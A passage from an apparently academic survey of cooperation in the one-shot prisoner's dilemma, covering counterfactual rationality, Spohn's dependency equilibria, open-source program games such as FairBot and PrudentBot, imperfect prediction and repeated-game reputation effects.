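The prediction also changes in the variant where Column gets 1.5 for defecting alone. In the standard theory, Column defects after working out that a rational Row will defect. Among translucent players, Column can't infer this, because a rational Row might cooperate. C also survives for Column, since it can yield a payoff of 2 and the worst payoff from D is 1.

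The theory does make definite predictions in some games. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, gives an example with three actions, here called High, Medium and Low. The entries are Row's payoffs, and Column's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Column plays High | Column plays Medium | Column plays Low |
|---|---|---|---|
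| **Row plays High** | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| **Row plays Medium** | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| **Row plays Low** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

High yields at least 5 and Low at most 3, so the players delete Low. With Low gone, High yields at least 8 and Medium at most 7, so they delete Medium too. Only High remains, whatever the players believe about how their choices depend on each other.

Fourny also proves that in a symmetric game the superrational action always survives this procedure. Each player gets at least as much when everyone plays the superrational action as when everyone plays any other single action. The superrational action's best payoff is therefore at least as high as any other action's worst payoff, so the first round can't delete it. Deleting other actions doesn't affect this argument, so the superrational action survives every round.

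Fourny correctly says that common counterfactual belief of rationality "subsumes" superrationality, but this gives little support to cooperation. Superrational players can meet Halpern and Pass's conditions, but so can other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four outcomes are consistent with those conditions, and the superrational outcome is just one of them.

The perfectly transparent equilibrium makes two assumptions that Halpern and Pass do not. Its players predict correctly, and a player who imagines switching assumes that they would still be rational. The argument that deleted (D,D) relied on both assumptions, because Row, after switching to C, had to know the outcome and be rational enough not to settle for (C,D). Without these assumptions, Row can think that cooperating would have led to (C,D), and so can reasonably defect.

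Halpern and Pass's theorem helps show what the independence condition does in the standard theorems. Both players defect if rationality is common knowledge and the condition holds, but any outcome can occur if we keep the counterpart of common knowledge of rationality and drop the condition. Common knowledge of rationality therefore favours neither (C,C) nor (D,D) without a further assumption about how the choices are related.

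### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Spohn's theory uses probabilities to represent the dependence between the players' choices. A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution over the outcomes in which every action a player might take maximizes that player's expected payoff, conditional on taking the action. Each player therefore treats their own choice as evidence about the other players' choices, as evidential decision theory recommends.

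Let u be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates, and w the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. Row then expects 2u from cooperating and 3w + (1 − w), or 1 + 2w, from defecting. If Row might do either, both must be equally good, so

2u = 1 + 2w, which means that u − w = 1/2.

So Column must be 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when Row cooperates than when Row defects. The same must hold with the roles reversed. If the choices were statistically independent, u and w would be equal, so no such equilibrium could exist.

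One can write down a whole family of equilibria that meet this condition. Pick any number p between 0 and 1 and give the outcomes these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| (C,C) | p(1 + p)/2 |
| (C,D) | p(1 − p)/2 |
| (D,C) | p(1 − p)/2 |
| (D,D) | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 |

Each player cooperates with probability p. Dividing the probability of (C,C) by p gives u = (1 + p)/2, the probability that the other player cooperates given that one cooperates. Dividing the probability of (D,C) by 1 − p gives w = p/2, the probability that the other player cooperates given that one defects. So u − w is always 1/2, as required, and each player expects a payoff of 1 + p from either action. If p is 1/2, for example, (C,C) and (D,D) each have probability 3/8, the other two outcomes each have probability 1/8, and both players expect 1.5.

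As p approaches 1, the probability of (C,C) approaches 1 and each player's expected payoff approaches 2. As p approaches 0, the probability of (D,D) approaches 1 and the expected payoff approaches 1. So both (C,C) and (D,D) are limits of dependency equilibria.

At (C,C) neither player defects, so calculating a payoff "given that Row defects" would mean dividing by zero. Spohn therefore defines equilibrium using limits, with sequences of probabilities that give every outcome some chance and approach the proposed equilibrium. The proposal qualifies if, along at least one such sequence, every action the players still use in the limit has a limiting payoff at least as high as the alternative's.

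Whether cooperating is the better choice at (C,C) depends on how the rare defections are correlated. Suppose (D,D) has a small probability ε, and (C,D) and (D,C) each have the much smaller probability ε². When Row defects, Column almost always defects too, so defecting yields about 1 and cooperating yields about 2. Now suppose (C,D) and (D,C) each have probability ε and (D,D) has probability ε². When Row defects, Column almost always cooperates, so defecting yields about 3, and cooperating is no longer the better choice. (C,C) still meets Spohn's definition, because the definition requires only one suitable sequence, and the first case provides it. Dekel and Gul's objection to the symmetry argument also applies to that sequence, because in it Column departs from the predicted choice almost whenever Row does.

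(C,D) isn't a dependency equilibrium. As its probability approaches 1, Row's payoff from cooperating approaches 0, while defecting always pays at least 1. (D,C) fails for the same reason, with Column in Row's place. Spohn's theory therefore rules out (C,D) and (D,C) as certain outcomes but doesn't decide between (C,C) and (D,D). One could select (C,C) by further assuming that players will settle on the equilibrium that is best for both.

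### The geometry of dependency equilibria

Spohn warned that computing these equilibria "seems to be a messy business", because it requires solving quadratic equations even for two players. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, quote this warning and treat the problem as one in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Multiplying out the denominators in Spohn's conditions gives polynomial equations, whose set of solutions they call the *Spohn variety*.

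A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but its Spohn variety is usually much larger. With two players and two actions each, it is typically a curve. With two players and three actions each, it has four dimensions, by a formula that Portakal and Sturmfels prove. So the theory usually predicts less about what players will do when they have more actions.

Portakal and Sturmfels also find that in a typical game with two actions each, the dependency equilibria form at most two separate arcs, and that some games have no dependency equilibrium that gives every outcome a positive probability. The prisoner's dilemma isn't typical in this sense, because its payoffs are symmetric. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) study a version with prison terms as payoffs and find that its variety consists of two curves, one of which runs from (C,C) to (D,D).

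The game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 also has two curves of equilibria. One is the family above, and the other contains equilibria in which the players get unequal payoffs. At one end of it, (C,C), (C,D) and (D,D) each have probability 1/3. Row then expects 1 from either action, and Column expects 2. So dependent choices needn't lead to equal payoffs, even in a symmetric game.

Portakal and Windisch count (C,D) and (D,C) as dependency equilibria too, because their definition is wider than Spohn's and allows sequences of numbers that aren't probabilities, such as negative or complex ones. The wider definition is convenient for the geometry, but it doesn't give Row a reason to cooperate with a defector.

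Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory*, prove that in every symmetric prisoner's dilemma, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection, and that (C,C) is a dependency equilibrium. Their printed sequence for (C,C) doesn't work for Column, whose payoff from defecting approaches 3 along it. The conclusion still holds, because the sequence in which (D,D) has probability ε and the mismatches, (C,D) and (D,C), have probability ε² works in every prisoner's dilemma.

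Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in every game with two players and two actions each, all Nash equilibria are dependency equilibria. Letting the players' choices depend on each other, as Spohn does, can therefore add cooperative equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Other work makes the large set of solutions easier to handle. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) presents software for computing the equations of Spohn varieties. *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) studies *conditional independence equilibria*, in which a network specifies which players' choices can depend on each other. In some games, these equilibria are better for the players than the Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places them between Nash and dependency equilibria. They are of little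 help in two-player games, because the two players are either linked, which gives Spohn's dependency equilibria, or not linked, which gives Nash equilibria.

### What each theory has to assume

The geometry describes which equilibria exist once choices can depend on each other, but it can't establish that the choices of two rational prisoners do. Like Fourny's theory and Halpern and Pass's, it assumes this dependence, which doesn't follow from common knowledge of rationality.

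| Theory | What it assumes | What it selects in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly transparent equilibrium (Fourny, after Dupuy) | Players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world | (C,C) only | Rationality may let Column predict Row's actual choice, but it doesn't ensure that the prediction would have changed with the choice |
| Common counterfactual belief of rationality (Halpern and Pass) | Players believe that others would stay rational if they themselves switched, but may expect others to switch too | All four outcomes | Players may expect to be matched, but common knowledge of rationality gives them no reason to |
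| Dependency equilibrium (Spohn) | Choices are statistically dependent, and players treat their own choices as evidence | (C,C), (D,D) and infinitely many mixtures | The probabilities already contain the dependence, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't supply it |

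## Programs that read each other before choosing

Fourny, Halpern and Pass, and Spohn all let Column's choice vary with Row's, but none of them explains how it could. It could if the choices were made by programs that inspect each other. In a *program game*, Row and Column each submit a computer program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program takes the text of the other as input and outputs C or D, and the players get the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 or 0. If Row submits a different program, Column's program gets a different input and may give a different output.

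Preston McAfee described this setting in an unpublished 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard arrived at it independently in the 1988 paper that restates Rapoport's argument. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) developed a formal theory of it. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Howard credits the idea to Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Binmore still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

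### Cooperating only with a copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all describe the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot. It compares the two texts character by character and doesn't need to work out what the other program will do.

CliqueBot seems to need a complete copy of itself inside itself to make the comparison, and that copy would need another inside it, and so on. Howard avoids this by writing the program in two parts, where the second part is the first part in quotation marks. The first part checks that the other program begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks, so only an identical program passes. Howard gives a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

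If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so Row gets at most 1. The same holds for Column, so the pair is an equilibrium. The dominance argument doesn't rule it out, because here each player's action depends on the program the other submits. Howard imagines a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect all play one another once. Each defector scores 9. Each CliqueBot scores 13, because it gets 2 instead of 1 against the other four CliqueBots.

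But Howard saw that anyone could add a few spaces to the program and adjust the quoted part to match. The new version would cooperate with its own copies and defect against the original. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even a comment, which has no effect when the program runs, is enough to break cooperation. The players must therefore settle on exactly the same text, and two prisoners who know only that both are rational have no way of doing this.

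Howard also describes two different programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself. P cooperates with Q, but two copies of P defect against each other. So being alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation between programs, which depends on how each program responds to the text it receives.

### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program might run the other program to see what it does. This works if only one side tries it. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that works out what a slower program will do and then makes the same choice. Whoever writes the slower program faces something like Newcomb's problem, and does best to make it cooperate. But if both programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

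A program can instead try to prove something about the other program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic can express claims about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

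A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft, although their reasoning looks as circular as mutual simulation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, and about 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

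The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof in that system, then the statement is true. The system can then prove the statement itself, by Löb's theorem. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove that conditional for every statement, including those it can't prove.

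Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the second program's code, if A has a proof, B is true. By the first program's code, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
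4. The axioms can prove step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code by elementary logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

The argument does not require the programs to be identical. They can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms. The pair is also an equilibrium, because no program can get 3 against FairBot, and cooperating with it yields 2.

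Critch and colleagues explain how the proof of Löb's theorem avoids the circularity. It uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs can then prove both the sentence and the fact that it has a proof, and from these they can prove that they will cooperate. Their code then makes them cooperate. So a proof of the sentence would lead to cooperation, which is what the sentence states. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so the programs cooperate.

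The same theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD, a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of CUPOD both find such a proof and defect, even though CUPOD sounds more cooperative than FairBot. The two programs are identical, have full access to each other's code, and play a symmetric game. Their choices match, as the symmetry argument predicts, but the outcome is (D,D). Whether the matching choices are to cooperate or defect depends on what the programs are designed to do when they find no proof.

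Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system in which the symbols for C and D are interchangeable. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

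### Later refinements

FairBot as first defined can't be run, because its search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain number of characters still cooperate if the limit is high enough. A low limit can change the outcome. For example, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit, but with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects.

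FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot may add the assumption that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot would defect, because FairBot could prove anything from inconsistent axioms, including that any opponent cooperates, and would then cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

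Another program in Critch and colleagues' paper, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". This rule is close to the symmetry argument written as code, and two copies of CIMCIC cooperate. The "if" is the one from elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. It led to absurd conclusions in Bonanno's $100 paradox but does no harm here. A short proof that CIMCIC will defect would also prove the conditional, so CIMCIC would cooperate, contradicting the proof. Reliable axioms therefore can't yield such a proof, and CIMCIC never bases its choice on one.

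Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, made simulation work by adding a little randomness. His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in a random decision to cooperate, which every program in the chain copies. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. A player who submits a program that always defects expects 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. This is 1.2 when ε is 0.1, and it is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below one half. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that programs of this kind respond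 identically to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the randomised simulator all cooperate with each other, provided PrudentBot's second test allows for the simulator's occasional random cooperation. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The table shows the action of the program in each row, assuming high limits on proof length.

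| Program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D | D | C | D |
| FairBot | C | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | C | C |
| CUPOD | C | D | D | C, while FairBot defects |
| Randomised simulator | C | D, except with probability ε | C | C |

Players who want to cooperate therefore both need to pick a program from the compatible family, but they don't need to agree on a text or even on a method.

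### Conditional strategies without computers

Some pairs of rules have no consistent outcome, and others have more than one. If Row's rule is to do the same as Column and Column's is to do the opposite of Row, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both rules are to imitate the other player, (C,C) and (D,D) both satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which is played. Written as programs, such pairs may run forever. Tennenholtz therefore allows only programs without loops, and Howard imposes a time limit. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, instead look for actions consistent with both rules, but Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such solutions or none.

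The problem is older than program games. Nigel Howard, whose metagames Rapoport came to favour, encountered it with players who respond to each other's strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoided it by arranging the strategies in levels. At the lowest level, both players choose to cooperate or defect. One level up, Column chooses among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. Row still just cooperates or defects. Cooperation isn't yet an equilibrium, because if Row cooperates, Column does better by switching from imitating to always defecting.

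At the next level, Row can choose a response to each of Column's four rules. Suppose Column imitates, and Row cooperates with an imitator but defects against the other three rules. Both then cooperate, and each gets 2. If Column switches to always defecting, both defect and Column gets 1. Switching to either of the other two rules gives Column 0, because Column cooperates while Row defects. If Row defected against an imitator, Column would defect too, and Row would get 1 instead of 2. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at this level and at every higher one.

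The levels prevent circular dependence between the players' rules, but the theory doesn't determine which player responds to the other's rule. Two prisoners in the same position would have to take different roles, so symmetry can't determine who takes which. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, calls the solution "descriptive, not normative".

The philosopher David Gauthier considered *transparent* players, whose intentions are completely visible to others. Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. It isn't clear what two such players would do, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Peter Danielson, another philosopher, turned the idea into programs and wrote an approximation of the constrained maximiser that cooperates with itself. Danielson's alternative, "reciprocal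 cooperation", differs by defecting against unconditional cooperators, which gets it 3 where the constrained maximiser gets 2. PrudentBot differs from FairBot in much the same way. Danielson's programs can't produce a move against every possible opponent.

### Many equilibria

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation an equilibrium but doesn't remove the other equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when programs play the game, so two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. This equilibrium is not very stable, because a player who expects the other to submit "always defect" gets 1 by submitting either that program or FairBot, and so loses nothing by offering to cooperate.

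Tennenholtz proves much more broadly that players can reach any combination of expected payoffs that their strategies could produce, as long as each gets at least the minimum the others can hold them to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, both players could submit the same program, under which Row cooperates for certain and Column cooperates with probability 0.6, and which defects against any program with different text. Row then expects 1.2 and Column 2.4. Neither gains by submitting something else, so even identical programs in a symmetric game can lead to unequal payoffs.

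No program is best against all opponents. As Barasz and colleagues point out, for any program there could be another that defects against only that program and cooperates with all the rest. The players still need a reason to expect one kind of opponent rather than another.

### Code that is true and binding

All these results require each program to read the code that determines the other player's action. If Row could display FairBot and then choose by hand, Column's program would cooperate, and Row would defect and get 3. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that if each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action they want, the equilibria without randomising have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is (D,D).

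Gauthier's transparent players face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when the player would do better by ignoring it. People and firms sometimes solve this with outside help. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts and price-matching clauses, which make one party's obligation depend on what the other does. The two prisoners have no court to enforce such an arrangement.

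### Knowing how the other player decides

Howard thought that program games made Rapoport's argument "completely clear", and described them as replacing the players' knowledge of each other's rationality with knowledge of each other's algorithms. With this change, Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does, an effect the original argument lacked, so a causal decision theorist can recommend FairBot as readily as an evidential one. The results therefore don't support cooperating with someone whose choice merely matches one's own.

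Reading each other's code does not lead to cooperation if both programs are rational in the minimal sense of always choosing the best reply. Each program could confirm this about the other, and both would defect. To get the mutual cooperation payoff of 2, the players have to submit programs that will cooperate even when defecting would give a higher payoff, and they must be unable to stop the programs from doing so.

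Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and think that people's ability to read each other resembles it only very slightly.

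## What remains when foresight is partial or absent

Two prisoners can't inspect each other's reasoning the way programs can inspect each other's code. Row may have weak or no evidence about what Column will do, and may be unsure whether Column is rational or what Column wants. We can drop the assumptions one at a time to see which of the two arguments depends on each.

### Playing without foresight

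If Row has no idea what Column will do and no reason to think their choices are connected, dominance still applies. Row should defect, and doesn't need to estimate how likely Column is to cooperate.

Row doesn't need a view on how to choose in ignorance, a question theorists dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes two proposed rules. The first treats all the other player's options as equally likely, and the second picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. Both favour defecting, the first by an expected payoff of 2 to 1 and the second by a worst payoff of 1 to 0.

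In some other games, foresight would change a player's choice. The entry's example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both rules favour hare, but a hunter who knew that the other would hunt stag would hunt stag too and get 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row learns that Column will cooperate, Row still does better by defecting and gets 3.

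The case for cooperating does need foresight, because without it Row can't rule out (C,D) and (D,C).

### How strong a correlation has to be

Row may think that the choices are connected without being certain of a match. As in Spohn's theory, let u and w be the probabilities that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates and given that Row defects. Row then expects 2u from cooperating and 1 + 2w from defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when

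2u > 1 + 2w, which means that u − w > 1/2.

So Row should cooperate only when Column is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Row cooperates than if Row defects. Row's choice depends on this gap, not on how likely Column is to cooperate overall. If u is 95 per cent and w is 50 per cent, Row expects 1.9 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and should defect. If u is 55 per cent and w is 4 per cent, Row expects 1.1 from cooperating and 1.08 from defecting, and should cooperate.

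Suppose Row assigns probability k to Column being a replica who will make the same choice. Otherwise, Column is a stranger who cooperates with probability c whatever Row does. Then u is k + (1 − k)c and w is (1 − k)c, so the gap between them is k. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate only if Column is more likely than not to be a replica.

If the probability of a match, m, is the same whichever choice Row makes, then u = m and w = 1 − m. The gap is 2m − 1, so the condition again comes to m above 75 per cent. For any payoffs, cooperating is better when mR + (1 − m)S is more than (1 − m)T + mP, which gives Marinoff's general threshold:

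m > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

T − S is the difference between the two mismatched outcomes, and R − P is the difference between the two matched ones. The more the players gain from both choosing C instead of D, the weaker the correlation can be.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | When an evidential reasoner cooperates | Threshold if one match rate applies to both choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | u − w > 0.5 | 75% |
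| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | u − w > 0.001 | 50.05% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3u − 4w > 1 | about 71.4% |

The dollar payoffs are from Lewis's version of the dilemma. Lewis states the condition in terms of the average of two match rates, one for each choice Row might make. The average must be above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The 3, 2, 1, 0 game has the same structure with r = 1/2, because defecting adds 1 to Row's payoff and Column's cooperation adds 2.

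Lewis accepted that both decision theories recommend defecting if the other prisoner is too unlike Row, or if r is too high. Another person in the same position may well predict Row's choice slightly better than chance, but cooperation in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game requires much greater accuracy.

In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Column's chance of cooperating with a defector matters as well as the gap. If that chance is one half, Row can expect 3 from defecting. Row gets at most 3 by cooperating, even if Column is certain to cooperate in return, so no value of u makes cooperating better.

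These thresholds don't matter to a causal decision theorist when the choices are causally independent. For that theorist, Row's choice doesn't affect whether Column *would* cooperate, so the gap is zero even if Row is certain that their choices will match.

Suppose that, instead of possibly being a replica, Column is connected to a machine that makes Column copy Row with probability k. The arithmetic is the same as before, but k is now the probability that Row's choice causes Column's, so a causal decision theorist should also cooperate if k is above one half.

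### When one player predicts the other

*Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) proposes a solution based on imperfect prediction. Brams treats the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem and assumes that both players' choices are predictable, with one player as leader and the other as follower. The result agrees with Nigel Howard's metagame solution, in which one player imitates and the other cooperates with an imitator, but Brams derives it from probabilities and expected payoffs.

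Much depends on where the probability of a correct prediction comes from. Weber (2016) reports in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* that Brams takes this probability as given from outside the game. Weber also reports that Sobel objects to doing this in Newcomb's problem because the probability may depend on the player's own choice, since a player can't rule out in advance being able to falsify the prediction.

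The follower's motives are another difficulty. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study games in which one player predicts the other's choice with a known accuracy p and then plays the best reply to the prediction. In the game below, which lowers all their payoffs by 1, the player in the rows has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but the predictor does best to match:

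| | Predictor plays C | Predictor plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Other player plays C** | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Other player plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (D,D). But if the other player knows the probability p that the predictor will foresee their choice correctly, their expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 75 per cent. The predictor then usually foresees cooperation and is glad to match it. Brams and Kilgour use this game to model the conflict between Iran and Israel over nuclear weapons in 2015.

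They exclude the prisoner's dilemma itself, because there the predictor also has a dominant strategy. A predictor who foresees cooperation does best to defect and get 3, so the other player has no reason to cooperate. Brams's leader and follower face the same difficulty. Accurate prediction leads to cooperation only if the follower will match the leader's cooperation, but a follower who plays the best reply will defect.

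### When a switch to defection might show

A player might also cooperate for fear that the other will notice a plan to defect. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) considers a player who intends to cooperate and thinks that, after a switch to defection, the other would notice with probability α and defect too. If the other doesn't notice, the player expects the other to cooperate with probability β.

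In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b. Switching to defection saves c, but it lowers the probability that the other cooperates from β to (1 − α)β. The expected loss is αβb, so the player should stick to cooperating if

αβb ≥ c.

The 3, 2, 1, 0 game has b = 2 and c = 1, so the condition is αβ ≥ 1/2. This is the same threshold as before, since αβ is the difference between the other player's probability of cooperating if Row cooperates and if Row defects. To meet this condition, a player who is 80 per cent confident that the other will cooperate must think that the other would notice a switch at least 62.5 per cent of the time. If β is below one half, even certain detection isn't enough, because the other player probably wasn't going to cooperate.

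In Capraro and Halpern's model, a player doesn't have to believe that the other player is rational, unlike players with common counterfactual belief of rationality. The other player might cooperate out of altruism or by mistake. The model also gives a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate if they believe that switching to defection would *make* the other player more likely to defect.

That belief is reasonable when people meet face to face, because guilt can show, and poker players look for signs of what their opponents hold. It is much harder to justify for prisoners in separate cells or strangers playing anonymously over computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring the belief with them from everyday life, and concede that it is "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory. Their model may therefore explain why some people cooperate, but it doesn't show that rational players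 who know they are isolated would. The condition also applies only to someone who already intends to cooperate and doesn't explain why a player would form that intention.

### Doubting the other player's rationality

Weakening common knowledge of rationality changes nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) explains why, using networks that represent who believes whom to be rational. In one of the paper's games, three players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of the others' numbers. If it is common belief that all three are rational, everyone picks 1. But if two of the players are adults who think the third, a child, is irrational, the adults can only narrow their own choices to between 1 and 5.

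Such beliefs matter only from the second round of elimination onwards, and the first round already eliminates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two rational players therefore defect whatever they believe about each other. Even in the variant where Column gets 1.5 for defecting alone, a slight doubt about Row's rationality doesn't make Column cooperate.

Doubt matters much more if the players meet repeatedly for a known number of rounds. The standard argument for defecting throughout, called *backward induction*, starts from the last round. Neither player can affect later play in that round, so both defect. In the second-to-last round, both know that they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they defect in this round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Over a hundred rounds, each player gets 100, but would have got 200 if both had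 always cooperated.

The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that slight doubt about a player's rationality can sustain cooperation in such a game if the game is long enough. For example, suppose Row thinks Column will almost certainly defect in every round, but has a small probability ε of playing tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying Row's previous move). Row can test this by cooperating in the first round. If Column defects, Row defects from then on. If Column cooperates, Row keeps cooperating until the last round, then defects.

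The test costs Row 1 if Column always defects. If Column plays tit for tat and there are N rounds, Row gets 2(N − 1) + 3, or 2N + 1, instead of the N + 2 that Row would get by always defecting. That is a gain of N − 1, so the test is worthwhile if

ε(N − 1) > 1 − ε, which means that ε > 1/N.

In a game of a hundred rounds, cooperating is worthwhile for Row if there is a little more than a 1 per cent chance that Column plays tit for tat. A rational Column who knows how Row thinks then has a reason to imitate tit for tat. Defecting at once gives Column 3 in the first round and about 1 in each later round, while imitating tit for tat gives 2 a round until near the end. The full analysis is more complicated, because Row has to allow for a rational Column eventually defecting.

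According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, backward induction may fail even if Row has no doubt that Column is rational, as long as Row thinks that Column might believe Row has such doubts. Backward induction therefore depends on many levels of certainty about each other's rationality. It also assumes that the players would remain certain after seeing evidence to the contrary, so even after a long run of mutual cooperation, each must still expect the other to defect in the next round.

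Some philosophers think the usual assumptions are self-defeating. If Row can make Column doubt Row's rationality by cooperating, and Column would respond by cooperating for most of the game, then Row does better by seeming irrational. The assumptions then appear to imply both that Row should always defect and that Row would gain by sometimes cooperating.

Players may also cooperate in a long game if they ignore very small gains. After 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player who defects in the last round gets 201 in total instead of 200. In a single round, defecting raises the payoff from 2 to 3, which is harder to ignore.

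These results don't support the symmetry argument. Players cooperate in the repeated game because their choices now affect what the other player does later, which can't happen in a single round. Doubt about rationality helps them cooperate, whereas the symmetry argument requires them to be certain of it.

### The case against assuming common knowledge of rationality

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that common knowledge of rationality is a simplifying technical assumption and not part of what it means for players to be rational. In one of his examples, two generals are on separate hills and can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. They will win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat.

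However many messages get through, the generals never reach common belief that both will attack, because the last sender can't be sure that his message arrived. If each general attacks only when he believes the other will, and they commonly believe this about each other, then they attack only if they commonly believe that both will. So they never attack. Lederman finds it absurd that they would hold back even after seventeen messages.

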